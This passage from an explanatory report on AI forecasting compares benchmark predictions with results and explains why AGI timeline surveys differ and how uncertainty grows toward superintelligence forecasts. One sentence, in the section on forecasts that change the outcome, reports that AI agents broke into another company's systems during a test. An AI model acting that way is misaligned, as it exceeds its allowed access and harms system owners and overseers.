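| RE-Bench (machine-learning research problems; 1 is a human expert baseline) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | 55%, or 71.7% with OpenAI's o3 | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2%, or 24% with o3 | 40% | 40.7% |
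| Combined annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who name computers or technology as the country's top problem | about 0.4% | 2% | about 0.6% |

Two of the five benchmark forecasts were almost exact, two were too low and one was too high. Some forecasters who underestimated scores on Cybench had ignored past rates of improvement. Others thought companies would avoid publishing high scores because these might make their models seem dangerous. The forecasters also gave only a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its rating of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risk from medium to high, which it did.

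Forecasters again underestimated AI progress in a more recent survey. The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public through its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). In late 2025, it asked about the hard section of LiveCodeBench Pro, a set of difficult programming problems. *LiveCodeBench Pro*, the paper that introduced the benchmark, reported that the best model solved none of the hard problems without external tools. The median expert predicted a best score of 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed.

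The experts' forecast was too low. It appears to have been wrong by four years, but the size of the error is uncertain because the result depends on very few problems. The benchmark changes its questions regularly, and GPT-5.2 took the set from the third quarter of 2025. A reader of the institute's report pointed out that this set had only 15 hard problems, of which GPT-5.2 solved five. Before that, the top four models had solved one each, and two of them had solved the same one. A 14% score would mean solving about two problems. If a model's true success rate were one in three, luck in the choice of 15 problems would typically move its score by about 12 percentage points in either direction. A later set could produce a lower score, but the institute's question is about the best result, so the answer for 2026 can't fall below 33%.

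Specialists who follow AI closely have also changed their minds in both directions. Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) lowers the estimated chance that AI will fully automate AI research before 2028, partly because 2025 had not brought unusually fast progress. A later post on the same blog, *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, says that several new models were well above expectations. It puts the doubling time of METR's task horizon in 2025 at about 3.5 months. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood had predicted about 170 days, according to a collection of predictions compiled by the LessWrong writer jessicata. Over a full year, the horizon would grow by a factor of about 4.4 at the predicted rate and almost 11 at the reported rate.

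### Predictions about AI at work

The best-known predictions that proved premature were about jobs. Geoffrey Hinton, whose research helped make modern neural networks possible, said at a 2016 conference in Toronto, "People should stop training radiologists now." He thought it "completely obvious" that "within five years deep learning is going to do better than radiologists", but added that it might take ten.

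Ten years later, hospitals still employ and train radiologists, so the advice was wrong. The prediction about capability is harder to judge. Software can match specialists at finding certain abnormalities on certain scans, and if Hinton meant only such tasks, he was partly right. But radiologists also interpret many kinds of image using the patient's history, advise other doctors and carry out procedures. AI had not taken over the whole job by 2021 or 2026. Hinton needed further assumptions to get from a forecast about reading images to a conclusion about how many radiologists would be needed.

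In March 2025, Anthropic's Dario Amodei predicted that AI would be writing 90% of the code within three to six months. When the six months ended, jessicata judged this false "in the relevant sense". Amodei had not said how to count the code. A count of all the lines that any program generates would be easy to inflate, so jessicata preferred to count the code that large technology companies put into use, and thought AI wrote less than 90% of it. In the discussion, one reader cited an evaluation that found the claim false even at Anthropic. Another noted that Amodei had been talking about jobs, which suggests he meant economically useful code.

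Amodei's deadline was wrong on every one of these readings except the one that counts everything. But he was right that AI would soon write much more code, and the surge in Anthropic's own output is one sign of this. The percentage is a poor guide to how many programmers a company needs, because programmers also decide what to build and check that it works.

jessicata reviews such predictions every year, and most of those about 2025 expected too much. One person predicted that Manus, an AI agent, would replace half of all white-collar jobs after six more months of improvement. Another gave a 60% chance that an OpenAI model would solve one of the Millennium Prize problems, famous open questions in mathematics, during 2025. Neither happened. Sceptics had some successes. Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of current AI methods, correctly predicted that no single system would solve more than four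 of ten difficult tasks by the end of the year. jessicata's own sceptical prediction, that models would still fail at a certain kind of word puzzle, was wrong.

As jessicata acknowledges, such a list over-represents people who expect rapid progress, so it can't show how accurate AI forecasters are in general. Some bold predictions also came true. Julian Schrittwieser, an AI researcher, expected models to work autonomously for full eight-hour days by mid-2026. If that means a 50% task horizon of eight hours, METR's 16-hour estimate for Claude Mythos Preview supports his prediction, at least for software.

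AI agents have progressed more slowly on practical errands. *Hurtling through 2026* revisits predictions about what agents would still be unable to do that year. At the time of the review, it was unclear whether an agent could plan a child's birthday party from start to finish. There was no sign that one could organize a typical 100-guest wedding, which involves comparing venues, negotiating with suppliers and tracking replies. The evidence is informal, because the reviewer assumed that news of such a wedding would have spread.

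### Do forecasters underestimate benchmarks and overestimate use?

These cases suggest a simple rule, that people expect too little of AI on tests and too much of it in the world. Sorting the forecasts by subject gives only partial support:

| | Too low | About right | Too high |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests | MATH and MMLU for 2022; the tournament's AI questions; Cybench; OSWorld; LiveCodeBench Pro | Steinhardt's forecasts for 2023; RE-Bench; FrontierMath | altered CIFAR-10 images; SWE-bench Verified |
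| Use and effects | AI company revenue | | Hinton on radiologists; Amodei on code; Manus and white-collar jobs; public concern |

The rows also differ in who made the forecasts. Most of the test forecasts are medians from groups that answered fixed questions, while most of the forecasts about use come from individuals who chose what to predict. Individuals can also be too optimistic about tests. One person on jessicata's list expected a score of 75% on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult questions, by the end of 2025, but the best score was 37.2%. The apparent difference between forecasts about tests and forecasts about use may therefore come partly from comparing group medians with bold individual claims.

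The survey for 2025 is a fairer comparison because the same people answered both kinds of question. They were roughly right about benchmarks. They overestimated public concern about technology by a factor of three but underestimated revenue by almost half, which is the opposite of the error the rule predicts.

Part of the revenue error came from the survey itself. Its starting figure of $4.7 billion used OpenAI's revenue from August 2024, and Epoch AI estimates that the true figure at the end of that year was about $6.4 billion. Many forecasters expected revenue to grow two- or threefold, but it grew almost fivefold. Even three times the corrected figure is only $19.2 billion, so most of the error remains.

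High revenue is evidence that customers will pay for AI, but not that AI can replace workers. A company may buy AI subscriptions for all its programmers and still keep them all. Forecasts of spending and of job losses could therefore be wrong in opposite directions, so a single rule about bias can't cover all forecasts of AI use.

Forecasters' accuracy depended more on the kind of task than on whether it was a test or a real job. They tended to underestimate AI on tasks that consist of text or code and have answers that a computer can check. They overestimated it on laundry, which requires handling physical objects, on images altered to deceive it, and on whole occupations, which involve a long series of different duties. SWE-bench Verified is an exception, because forecasters overestimated AI on it even though it consists of code that a computer can check. So few questions have been scored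 that this pattern is only a reasonable guess.

### Does short-range skill carry over to the later stages?

The tournament was partly an attempt to find out whether the people who forecast the next few years best also agreed about the distant future, which would be a reason to trust their view. The Forecasting Research Institute compared participants' accuracy on the resolved questions with their estimates of the risk of catastrophe by 2100. The correlations were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant.

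The finding has two limits. It compares accuracy with what people believe about the distant future, not with what will happen, so it can't show whether the best short-range forecasters are right about the long run. A noisy measure of skill would also hide a real connection. If accuracy on the resolved questions is partly luck, then

observed correlation = true correlation × √r

where r is the share of the variation in people's accuracy scores that reflects lasting skill. If r were one quarter, the observed correlation would be only half the true one. Only 38 questions had resolved, and many had unsurprising answers, so r may well be low.

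The survey for 2025 produced a similar result. People who expected machines to surpass humans at every task by 2030 predicted faster progress on benchmarks than those who expected it later, but the two groups were about equally accurate. The later group did slightly better, by an amount that could easily be due to chance. Some people accept that benchmark scores will rise quickly but doubt that this brings general intelligence much closer, and scoring benchmark forecasts can't show whether they are right.

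Superforecasters' good calibration may not carry over to questions about AI. Forecasters become calibrated by making many predictions and learning how they turned out. Superforecasters have practiced mostly on short-range questions about politics and economics, where large changes are uncommon and cautious forecasts are usually more accurate. The same caution would have made them less accurate on the AI questions. Hadshar notes in *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* that there is little evidence that their advantage extends to technical subjects, long periods or events unlike those of the past.

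Forecasters also lack the feedback on long-range questions that would teach them to improve. The tournament could not pay people in 2022 for being right about 2100, so on these questions it rewarded them for predicting the answers of other skilled forecasters. This encourages careful thought, but it also rewards people for giving the same wrong answer as everyone else.

Some answers about the distant future were inconsistent with one another. After the tournament, superforecasters gave a 3% chance that the world economy would grow by more than 15% in a single year by 2100. They gave a 3.8% chance of "transformative AI" by 2070, which the organisers defined by the same growth threshold. An event can't be more likely to happen by 2070 than by 2100. The wider group of experts made a larger error, with 10% by 2100 and 16% by 2070. Calling the event "transformative AI" had affected people's answers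 more than adding 30 years. Outcomes eventually reveal mistakes like this in near-term forecasts.

A few early results would also have to be very strong evidence to settle the largest disagreements. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes 22 people who tried to find questions resolving by 2030 that would change their minds. The concerned group gave a 20% chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, and the sceptical group gave 0.12%. A sceptic would need evidence about 200 times more likely if the catastrophe is coming than if it is not to move from 0.12% to 20%. Unexpectedly good results on mathematics tests are much weaker evidence, because a sceptic can accept that AI will become very capable and still expect people to keep control of it.

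The tournament's next large group of questions resolves in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and AI experts 9%. Researchers will then be able to check whether forecasters who did well over two or three years also did well over eight.

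## Why do current forecasts of AGI differ by decades?

Forecasts of AGI made since 2022 range from the present to the twenty-second century. Forecasters disagree about how fast AI will improve, but the range also depends on the wording of the questions and on who answers them.

### The latest dates

AI Impacts surveyed AI researchers in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024, according to its *FAQ* on the survey's methods. The two main milestones the survey covers are high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), in which machines outdo people at every task, and full automation of labour (FAOL), in which machines outdo them in every occupation. The December 2024 results came out in September 2026. *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news article from Portfolio, reports the main figures.

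The Forecasting Research Institute asked its LEAP panel about AGI in April and May 2026. Its paper, *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), defines AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. The system must do so on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance that, before 2100, most of the panel would agree that such a system exists.

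The news site Cybernews ran a smaller survey of 103 researchers in early October 2026. According to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026), a system only has to match a well-trained person on a wide range of intellectual tasks, including some outside its original training, to count as AGI under the survey's definition.

Company leaders give some of the earliest dates. Sarma and colleagues wrote in early 2026 that some of them expected AGI within one to four years. In late November, Shane Legg of Google DeepMind raised his probability of AGI before 2028 from 50% to 65%, according to Inc. Russia. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, hinted in September that the company's new model, Astra, might mark the start of the AGI era, according to Insider.gr's Greek version of a Bloomberg article.

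The table lists the main forecasts. The 80% dates for 2023 come from a reanalysis of the survey by Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*

| Date asked | Who answered | Target | Median | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| mid-2022 | AI researchers | HLMI | 2060 | 10% by 2029 |
| late 2023 | AI researchers | HLMI | 2047 | 10% by 2027, 80% by 2110 |
| late 2023 | AI researchers | FAOL | 2116 | 10% by 2037, 80% by 2843 |
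| December 2024 | AI researchers | HLMI | 2042 | – |
| December 2024 | AI researchers | FAOL | 2098 | – |
| April–May 2026 | LEAP experts | most of the panel agrees that AGI exists, if that happens before 2100 | 2050 | 25% by 2039, 75% by 2065 |
| April–May 2026 | LEAP superforecasters | same as for the experts | 2047 | – |
| July 2026 | about 1,800 Metaculus users | "weakly general AI" | August 2028 | – |
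| July 2026 | about 1,900 Metaculus users | "first general AI system" | October 2032 | – |
| October 2026 | 103 AI researchers | AGI at the level of a well-trained person | 2029–2031 | 22% say it exists, 4% say it is impossible |
| November 2026 | Shane Legg | AGI | before 2028 | 65% before 2028 |

The LEAP median leaves out the 20% chance that the panel will not agree before 2100. With that chance included, the overall probability reaches 50% when the probability conditional on agreement before 2100 reaches 62.5% (0.5/0.8). Since 62.5% is halfway between 50% and 75%, the date halfway between the experts' dates for those two probabilities gives an overall median of roughly 2057. This is approximate because it combines medians from separate answers.

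### Tasks and occupations

The largest gap in the table is between two targets that seem almost identical. Grace and colleagues told respondents in 2023 that HLMI arrives when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". FAOL arrives "when all occupations are fully automatable", meaning that machines could do any occupation better and more cheaply than human workers. Both definitions exclude work for which being human is an advantage in itself, such as serving on a jury, and both concern feasibility, not adoption.

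In 2023, the median forecasts for when machines will be able to do every task and when they will be able to do every occupation were 69 years apart. The gap also exceeded 60 years in 2016 and 2022, and it was still 56 years in December 2024. The two dates should be close, because an occupation consists of tasks, and machines that can do every task should be able, or nearly able, to do every occupation.

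Grace and colleagues do not know why the HLMI and FAOL forecasts differ, but they point to differences between the questions. Only the HLMI question included the assumption that science continues without major disruption. Before the FAOL question, respondents estimated when machines could replace truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and named an occupation they expected to be among the last automated. Thinking about particular jobs may have reminded them of obstacles they would overlook when asked about "every task". The jobs they named most often were in computing and mathematics, where AI has since advanced quickly.

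Some respondents may also have ignored the instruction about adoption. Sarma and colleagues describe FAOL as requiring economic deployment, although the definition explicitly excludes that requirement. If specialists who write about the survey can misread the question this way, busy respondents probably can too.

Adamczewski found that people report the HLMI date far more often than the FAOL date. Someone who knows only the HLMI date of 2047 may therefore think researchers expect full automation much sooner than their FAOL answers suggest.

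Definitions don't explain every gap. LEAP's experts gave 2050 for AGI, while the researchers in the December 2024 survey gave 2042 for HLMI, even though LEAP's target looks easier in most respects. HLMI covers physical work and requires machines to be cheaper than people, while LEAP's version of AGI leaves out physical work and may cost five times as much as a person. One possible reason for LEAP's later date is that LEAP asks when most panelists will agree that AGI exists, which could be years after it does.

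A single forecaster can also give dates a decade apart for when AI will be able to do jobs and when it will be doing them. Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions* gives a 50% chance that AI will be able to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs by 2034, and a 50% chance that it will be doing half of those jobs within another ten years.

Some forecasts of AGI don't define it. The *State of AI Report 2026*, by the investor Nathan Benaich, ends its predictions for the following year with "AGI 2027". Lee (2026), in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*, points out that Benaich's team scores its old predictions every year and counted two of the previous ten as correct, five as partly correct and three as wrong. When a prediction has several conditions, the team checks all of them, but "AGI 2027" has none to check.

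### The wording of the question

Even with one definition, the answer depends on how researchers ask for it. Grace and colleagues randomly gave each respondent one of two formats. In the fixed-probabilities format, people state the year by which they think HLMI has a 10%, 50% or 90% chance of being feasible. In the fixed-years format, they state its probability within 10, 20 or 40 years. The median answers were:

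| Fixed probabilities | Fixed years |
|---|---|
| 10% chance in 5 years | within 10 years: 10% |
| 50% chance in 20 years | within 20 years: 30% |
| 90% chance in 50 years | within 40 years: 50% |

In Grace and colleagues' survey, respondents who were asked to name a year gave high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) a 50% chance of arriving within 20 years, while those asked to name a probability reached 50% only at 40 years. After the researchers fitted curves to the answers, the waits were 17 and 34 years, which put HLMI in about 2040 or 2057. The published estimate of 2047 gives both formats equal weight, and nobody knows which is more accurate.

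The effect is even larger for FAOL. The median respondent gave it a 50% chance within 70 years in the fixed-probabilities format, but only a 10% chance within 50 years in the fixed-years format.

Unusual questions are also easy to misreport. LEAP asked its experts what share of the panel would say in 2030 that AI had followed a "rapid" scenario, and the average answer was 23%. The Forecasting Research Institute first presented this as a probability, but corrected the wording after a critic with the username titotal objected, according to a discussion of the institute's *Introducing LEAP*. A predicted share of the panel differs from a probability because a person who is certain that 23% will choose the rapid scenario may also be certain that another scenario will get more votes.

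### Averaging people who disagree

A survey's median date depends on how the analysts combine the answers. As with the 2016 milestones, AI Impacts averages the probability curves of all n respondents, where Fᵢ(t) is one person's probability of arrival by year t:

F(t) = (1/n) Σ Fᵢ(t)

The published median is the year in which the respondents' average probability that AGI has arrived reaches 50%. If one respondent is certain that AGI will arrive in 2035 and another is certain that it will arrive in 2100, their average is 50% from 2035 until 2100. Any year in between could therefore be the median, even though neither respondent expects AGI to arrive then.

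Adamczewski found one large group of respondents who thought full automation of labor (FAOL) almost impossible by 2080 or 2100, and another who thought it almost certain by then. Averaging the years directly would summarize the answers poorly, because a few people gave enormous numbers that raised the mean wait for a 50% chance of FAOL to about 784,000 years.

Adamczewski combined the HLMI and FAOL answers and used the median respondent's probability instead of the average. This gives a 20% chance of full automation by 2048, 50% by 2073 and 80% by 2103. He has very little confidence that the median is the better choice. The same survey can support a headline date of 2047, 2073 or 2116, depending on how one analyses the answers.

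### Who answers, and what they stand to gain

Surveys of AI researchers represent only the people who reply. In 2023, 15% of those contacted took part, and in December 2024, 10% did. Grace and colleagues looked for signs of participation bias but could not know what dates the other 85% would have given. Forecasts also varied with background, as respondents who had studied for their first degree in Asia expected HLMI 11 years earlier than the rest.

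Portfolio reports that the AI Impacts survey probably includes too few people from the leading AI companies, which now publish less in the journals and conferences it draws respondents from. This probably makes the survey's forecast dates later, since the company staff Field and colleagues interviewed were less sceptical of explosive progress than academics were.

Company leaders know about models that outsiders have not seen, but they also benefit from predicting early dates because investors are more willing to pay for data centres if they expect AGI soon. Benaich also has a stake in the industry because he runs the investment firm Air Street Capital. Groups that warn about AI get more attention when the danger seems close, and sceptics also have readers to keep. Respondents in a large survey have little to gain from any particular date, but they also have little reason to spend long on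 the question.

An early check suggests that company leaders' incentives have not made their short-term forecasts worse than other people's. Todd (2026), in *AI wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared several groups' forecasts with 18 months of progress. He found that superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most, and experts somewhat less. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, and advances they expected in six months typically took six to 18 months.

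Applying the same correction to AGI would turn one to four years into one to 12 years, or roughly 2027 to 2038. Even 2038 is earlier than LEAP's median. But Todd based this correction on developments that arrived within 18 months, and nobody has tested it on anything as broad as AGI. He had also argued in 2025 that AGI by 2030 was a serious possibility, so he is not a neutral judge of who was right.

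### Forecasts that change the outcome

People act on forecasts of AGI, and their actions can change when it arrives, an effect called reflexivity. A forecast that AGI will arrive soon may attract money for chips and data centres, which brings AGI closer. It may also frighten governments and companies into slowing down.

Some of the evidence is circular because forecasts influence the evidence later used to support them. Sarma and colleagues treat investment in AI as a useful signal because investors risk their own money. But if investors bought AI chips because they had read forecasts of early AGI, their spending partly results from those forecasts. A forecaster who then cites the spending as independent support counts the same opinion twice.

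There are also signs of the opposite effect. In September 2026 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, told staff that he was open to slowing the company's development, and Dario Amodei of Anthropic publicly called for a slowdown, according to Insider.gr. The forecasts were probably not the main reason for these statements, since AI agents had broken into another company's systems during a test that summer.

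Some forecasters deal with this by stating a condition. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, expect an AI that can replace a company's human researchers in 2027, provided there is no substantial deliberate slowdown. The overall probability also depends on how likely a slowdown is:

P(AGI by T) = P(slowdown) × P(AGI by T if slowdown) + P(no slowdown) × P(AGI by T if no slowdown)

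Suppose two people both give AGI by 2030 a 60% chance without a slowdown and a 20% chance with one. If they both think a slowdown is 30% likely, their overall probability is 48%. One may publish the 60% forecast, which is conditional on no slowdown, and the other the 48% forecast, although they agree on all the probabilities. Conditional forecasts are also harder to score. If AGI has not arrived by the date, a forecaster can point to a slowdown, and others may dispute whether it was substantial enough to count.

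### What a moving date shows

The median forecast for HLMI barely moved between 2016 and 2022, from 2061 to 2060, but then moved to 2047 in 2023 and 2042 in 2024. Researchers had plenty of new evidence after ChatGPT and GPT-4, which is a reasonable basis for changing a forecast. AI Impacts also expanded the survey from two publication venues to six in 2023, but this had no notable effect on opinion. The question format does not explain the change either, because even the fixed-years answers in 2023 implied a wait of 34 years, less than the 37 years from both formats together in 2022.

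The median forecast moved by 13 years between 2022 and 2023, but the two formats in 2023 gave results 17 years apart. The direction of the change is therefore better supported than any of the dates.

The forecast date for FAOL moved 48 years earlier over the same period. This shift was larger in years than the one for HLMI because FAOL was expected much later, but the two were about equal as a share of the expected wait. The wait fell from 37 to 24 years for HLMI and from 142 to 93 years for FAOL, a drop of about 35% in both cases.

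Sound forecasters should not be able to predict the direction of their next revision. Their probability today should equal the average of the probabilities they expect to hold later:

p(today) = Σ P(news) × p(after that news)

Suppose someone gives AGI by 2040 a 40% chance. They think next year's models are 80% likely to be impressive, which would raise their estimate to 50%. Otherwise, they would lower it to 30%. Their estimate should already be 46% (0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.3). A long run of revisions in one direction therefore suggests that forecasters are reacting too slowly. Two large moves toward earlier dates are weak evidence of this, since two moves in a row would go the same way half the time by chance.

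A better test is whether the forecasters had considered the news possible. In 2022 researchers expected AI to need several more years for tasks that it did within months, so their confidence about those tasks was unfounded. Their dates for HLMI are harder to judge. The dates for the 32 shorter-term milestones moved earlier by only one year on average, while the date for HLMI moved by 13. If progress toward the milestones was only a little faster than expected, much of the change in the HLMI date must come from a new view of what comes after them. That may be a sensible correction, but it suggests that the old date had little basis.

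Sarma and colleagues think the shift deserves more trust because surveys, prediction markets and models based on computing power all moved in the same direction. But these methods are less independent than they look, because survey respondents and Metaculus users saw the same new AI models and could read one another's forecasts.

A forecast date can also move later without any sign that progress has slowed. Metaculus's date for "weakly general AI" moved later between August 2025 and July 2026, while AI systems became more capable. Suppose that at the start of 2026 a forecaster spreads the probability of AGI evenly over the five years to the end of 2030. The median is the middle of 2028. If 2026 passes without AGI, the four remaining years get 25% each, and the median moves six months later, to the end of 2028. But the expected wait has fallen from two and a half years to two. Metaculus also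 decides its questions by specific thresholds, and AI can improve greatly at other things without reaching them.

The size of a forecaster's revision shows how strong they think the new evidence is. When Legg raised his probability of AGI before 2028 from 50% to 65%, his odds went from 1:1 to about 1.9:1. He did so during a run of scientific results from AI, some of which nobody had independently checked. If those results were his reason, he must think they are almost twice as likely in a world where AGI arrives before 2028 as in one where it doesn't.

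### Disagreement under a shared definition

Giving everyone the same definition removes only part of the disagreement. The 103 researchers in the Cybernews survey all had the same definition of AGI, yet 22% said that it already exists, 24% expected it within two years and 19% in three to five years. By Adamczewski's calculation, the middle half of respondents to the 2023 survey put the chance of full automation by 2048 anywhere from 1% to 60%. Few respondents seem to have realized how far apart they were. When Grace and colleagues asked some of them how much they disagreed with the typical AI researcher about the date of HLMI, only 10% answered "a lot".

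Forecasts also differ when the question is more exact. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a pilot study in which forecasters estimated the chance that AI would soon progress as much in two years as it had in the six years from 2018 to 2024. The median estimate was 20% among specialists in AI forecasting and 8% among superforecasters. The researchers whom Field and colleagues interviewed also used terms such as "intelligence explosion" and "takeoff" in similar ways, but they disagreed greatly about when it would happen and how fast.

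Forecasts differ partly because researchers disagree about whether current methods are enough to reach AGI. In the Cybernews survey, 52% said that AGI needs a fundamental breakthrough, 19% said that current methods are enough, and 26% said that they might be. Someone who thinks a breakthrough is necessary has little to base a date on, because past trends don't show when it will happen.

Forecasters also disagree about how far success on today's tests is from AGI. LEAP's median expert expected AI to complete eight-hour software tasks with 80% reliability, on METR's measure, by 2030, and AGI to arrive by 2050 if it comes this century. The superforecasters' dates were 2028 and 2047. Both groups therefore expected a gap of about two decades. Astral Codex Ten uses the same measure to argue for a much shorter gap, reasoning that AI is already clever enough for most office work and mainly needs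 to become more reliable and independent.

Faster progress on the tests would not settle the disagreement. When LEAP's survey opened in April 2026, the best AI system had an 80% task horizon of 1.5 hours, and the median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year. In May, while the survey was still open, METR reported 3.1 hours for Claude Mythos Preview. An expert could accept that the eight-hour mark will come before 2030 and still think AGI is two decades further away.

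Forecasters also interpret the evidence from inside AI companies differently. In November 2026, Lifland and colleagues moved their dates earlier after METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as before. Naam argued the same month in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that data from OpenAI and Google show AI handling much shorter tasks in real research than benchmark trends suggest. The length of task that AI could do inside OpenAI with an 80% success rate grew far more slowly from June to October than those trends predicted.

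Both findings could be correct, because METR estimated the speed of research at Anthropic, while Naam looked at the length of tasks that AI can finish at other companies. AI could speed up research by doing many short tasks while people still handle the long and messy ones. Forecasters who think faster research will soon make AI good at long, messy tasks expect AGI within a few years, while those who think such tasks are the hardest part of the problem expect it much later.

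## Why does uncertainty grow from one stage to the next?

A forecast date for superintelligence usually starts from a forecast date for AGI, so it includes any error in that date plus any error in the forecaster's assumptions about the years in between. How fast the total error grows depends on the reasoning behind the forecast.

### Extending a trend

Suppose a forecaster takes METR's task horizon, the length of task that an AI system completes half the time, and assumes that it will keep doubling at a steady rate. The time needed to reach a target is

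T = D × log₂(H/h)

where h is the horizon today, H is the target and D is the doubling time. Two values of D are defensible. METR found a doubling time of 89 days in the data since 2024 and 196 days in the whole series since 2019, which combines its newer estimates with older ones for three early models.

The table starts from a horizon of 16 hours. The first target, 2,000 hours, is about one year of full-time work and could stand for AGI. The second, 2 million hours, is a thousand such years and could stand for superintelligence. The third roughly matches the strict definition from Genewein and colleagues, which implies the work of 10,000 experts over ten years.

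| Target | Doublings | Years at 89 days each | Years at 196 days each | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 hours | 7.0 | 1.7 | 3.7 | about 2 years |
| 2 million hours | 16.9 | 4.1 | 9.1 | about 5 years |
| 200 million hours | 23.6 | 5.7 | 12.7 | about 7 years |

The forecaster is unsure only about the doubling time, but any error in it repeats with every doubling, so the range of possible dates is wider for targets that are more doublings away.

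An error in the starting point matters less, because it moves every date by the same amount. The journalist Timothy Lee (2026) notes in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that METR's confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours. The two ends are 3.7 doublings apart. For any target, that is 11 months of progress at the faster rate or two years at the slower one.

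The doubling time is the better-measured of the two. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) recalculated METR's results while allowing for uncertainty about how long people take on each task. A systematic error in the human times could raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. Even so, a 10% error in a doubling time of 196 days shifts the forecast date for a 2,000-hour horizon by about four months and the date for a 2-million-hour horizon by about 11 months. Reanalysing the old data also can't show whether the trend since 2024 or the trend since 2019 is the better guide to the next decade.

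The targets are also arbitrary. If a one-month horizon were enough, AGI would come 0.9 to 1.9 years sooner than in the table. For superintelligence, the choice between 2 million and 200 million hours moves the date by 1.6 to 3.6 years. This uncertainty is larger because definitions of superintelligence differ more widely.

The formula also treats every doubling as equally hard. Fithian (2026) tested this on METR's 228 tasks in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* and found that difficulty for AI hardly rises between two-minute and 30-minute tasks. Going from three minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. Outside that range, difficulty rose about as steadily as METR assumes. But the tasks are all far shorter than 2,000 hours, and difficulty could level off again or rise much faster for longer ones.

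Longer tasks may also demand abilities that METR's original tasks did not test. METR's November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), added longer and more open-ended tasks. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some capabilities were still growing exponentially, but models did worse on tasks that require judgment. METR's staff considered none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, and the models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. If AGI requires this kind of judgment, AI could reach the 2,000-hour mark on checkable tasks well before it reaches AGI.

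Growth in AI capabilities may not stay exponential. Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, fitted an S-shaped curve to METR's data up to November 2025. On their curve, growth had started to slow in June 2025. They claimed only that the data could not rule out either an exponential or an S-shaped curve.

Later results count against that particular curve. An S-curve of this kind is halfway to its ceiling when growth starts to slow. If growth had started to slow in mid-2025, when the best horizons were around two hours, the ceiling would be about four hours. Even the low end of METR's interval for Claude Opus 4.6 is above that.

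Ge and colleagues' second model is harder to dismiss. In it, capability is the product of two technologies, the basic language model and its training in step-by-step reasoning, and each follows its own S-curve. Capability can appear to grow exponentially as long as a new technology takes off whenever an older one levels off. Growth ends once new technologies stop arriving. A forecast that covers 17 doublings therefore depends on more such breakthroughs than one that covers seven.

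### When progress changes its own speed

Many forecasts of superintelligence rely on I. J. Good's feedback loop, in which each AI system speeds up work on the next. A small difference in the strength of this feedback has little effect at first but an enormous one later.

Suppose the first doubling of capability takes one year. In one possible future, each later doubling takes 0.9 times as long as the one before, because AI helps more and more. In another, each takes 1.1 times as long as the one before, because the remaining problems get harder faster than AI's help can compensate.

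| Doublings | Each takes 0.9 times as long | All take one year | Each takes 1.1 times as long |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.7 years | 3 years | 3.3 years |
| 7 | 5.2 years | 7 years | 9.5 years |
| 10 | 6.5 years | 10 years | 15.9 years |
| 17 | 8.3 years | 17 years | 40.5 years |

If the first doubling takes one year and each later doubling takes 0.9 times as long as the one before, the total time can never exceed ten years (1/(1 − 0.9)), however many doublings there are. That would be a singularity in the mathematical sense. If each doubling instead takes 1.1 times as long as the one before, the total time has no limit.

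After three doublings, the two futures are only seven months apart. Someone who had watched AI for three years would have to tell them apart using measurements like the one for Claude Opus 4.6, which has an uncertainty range of more than three doublings. Tetlock and colleagues mention a similar problem in weather forecasting, where tiny errors in the starting data make a simulation badly wrong within weeks.

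METR found that progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled in speed, which is the best evidence so far of how strong the feedback is. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the speed-up, and it attributed about 80% of the speed-up to AI, though with a lot of uncertainty.

A speed-up of this size could be the start of an accelerating series or a single step. If AI tools made research twice as fast and then helped no further, each doubling would take half as long as before, but the doublings would not keep getting shorter. Forecasters would need to measure a second speed-up to distinguish between these possibilities.

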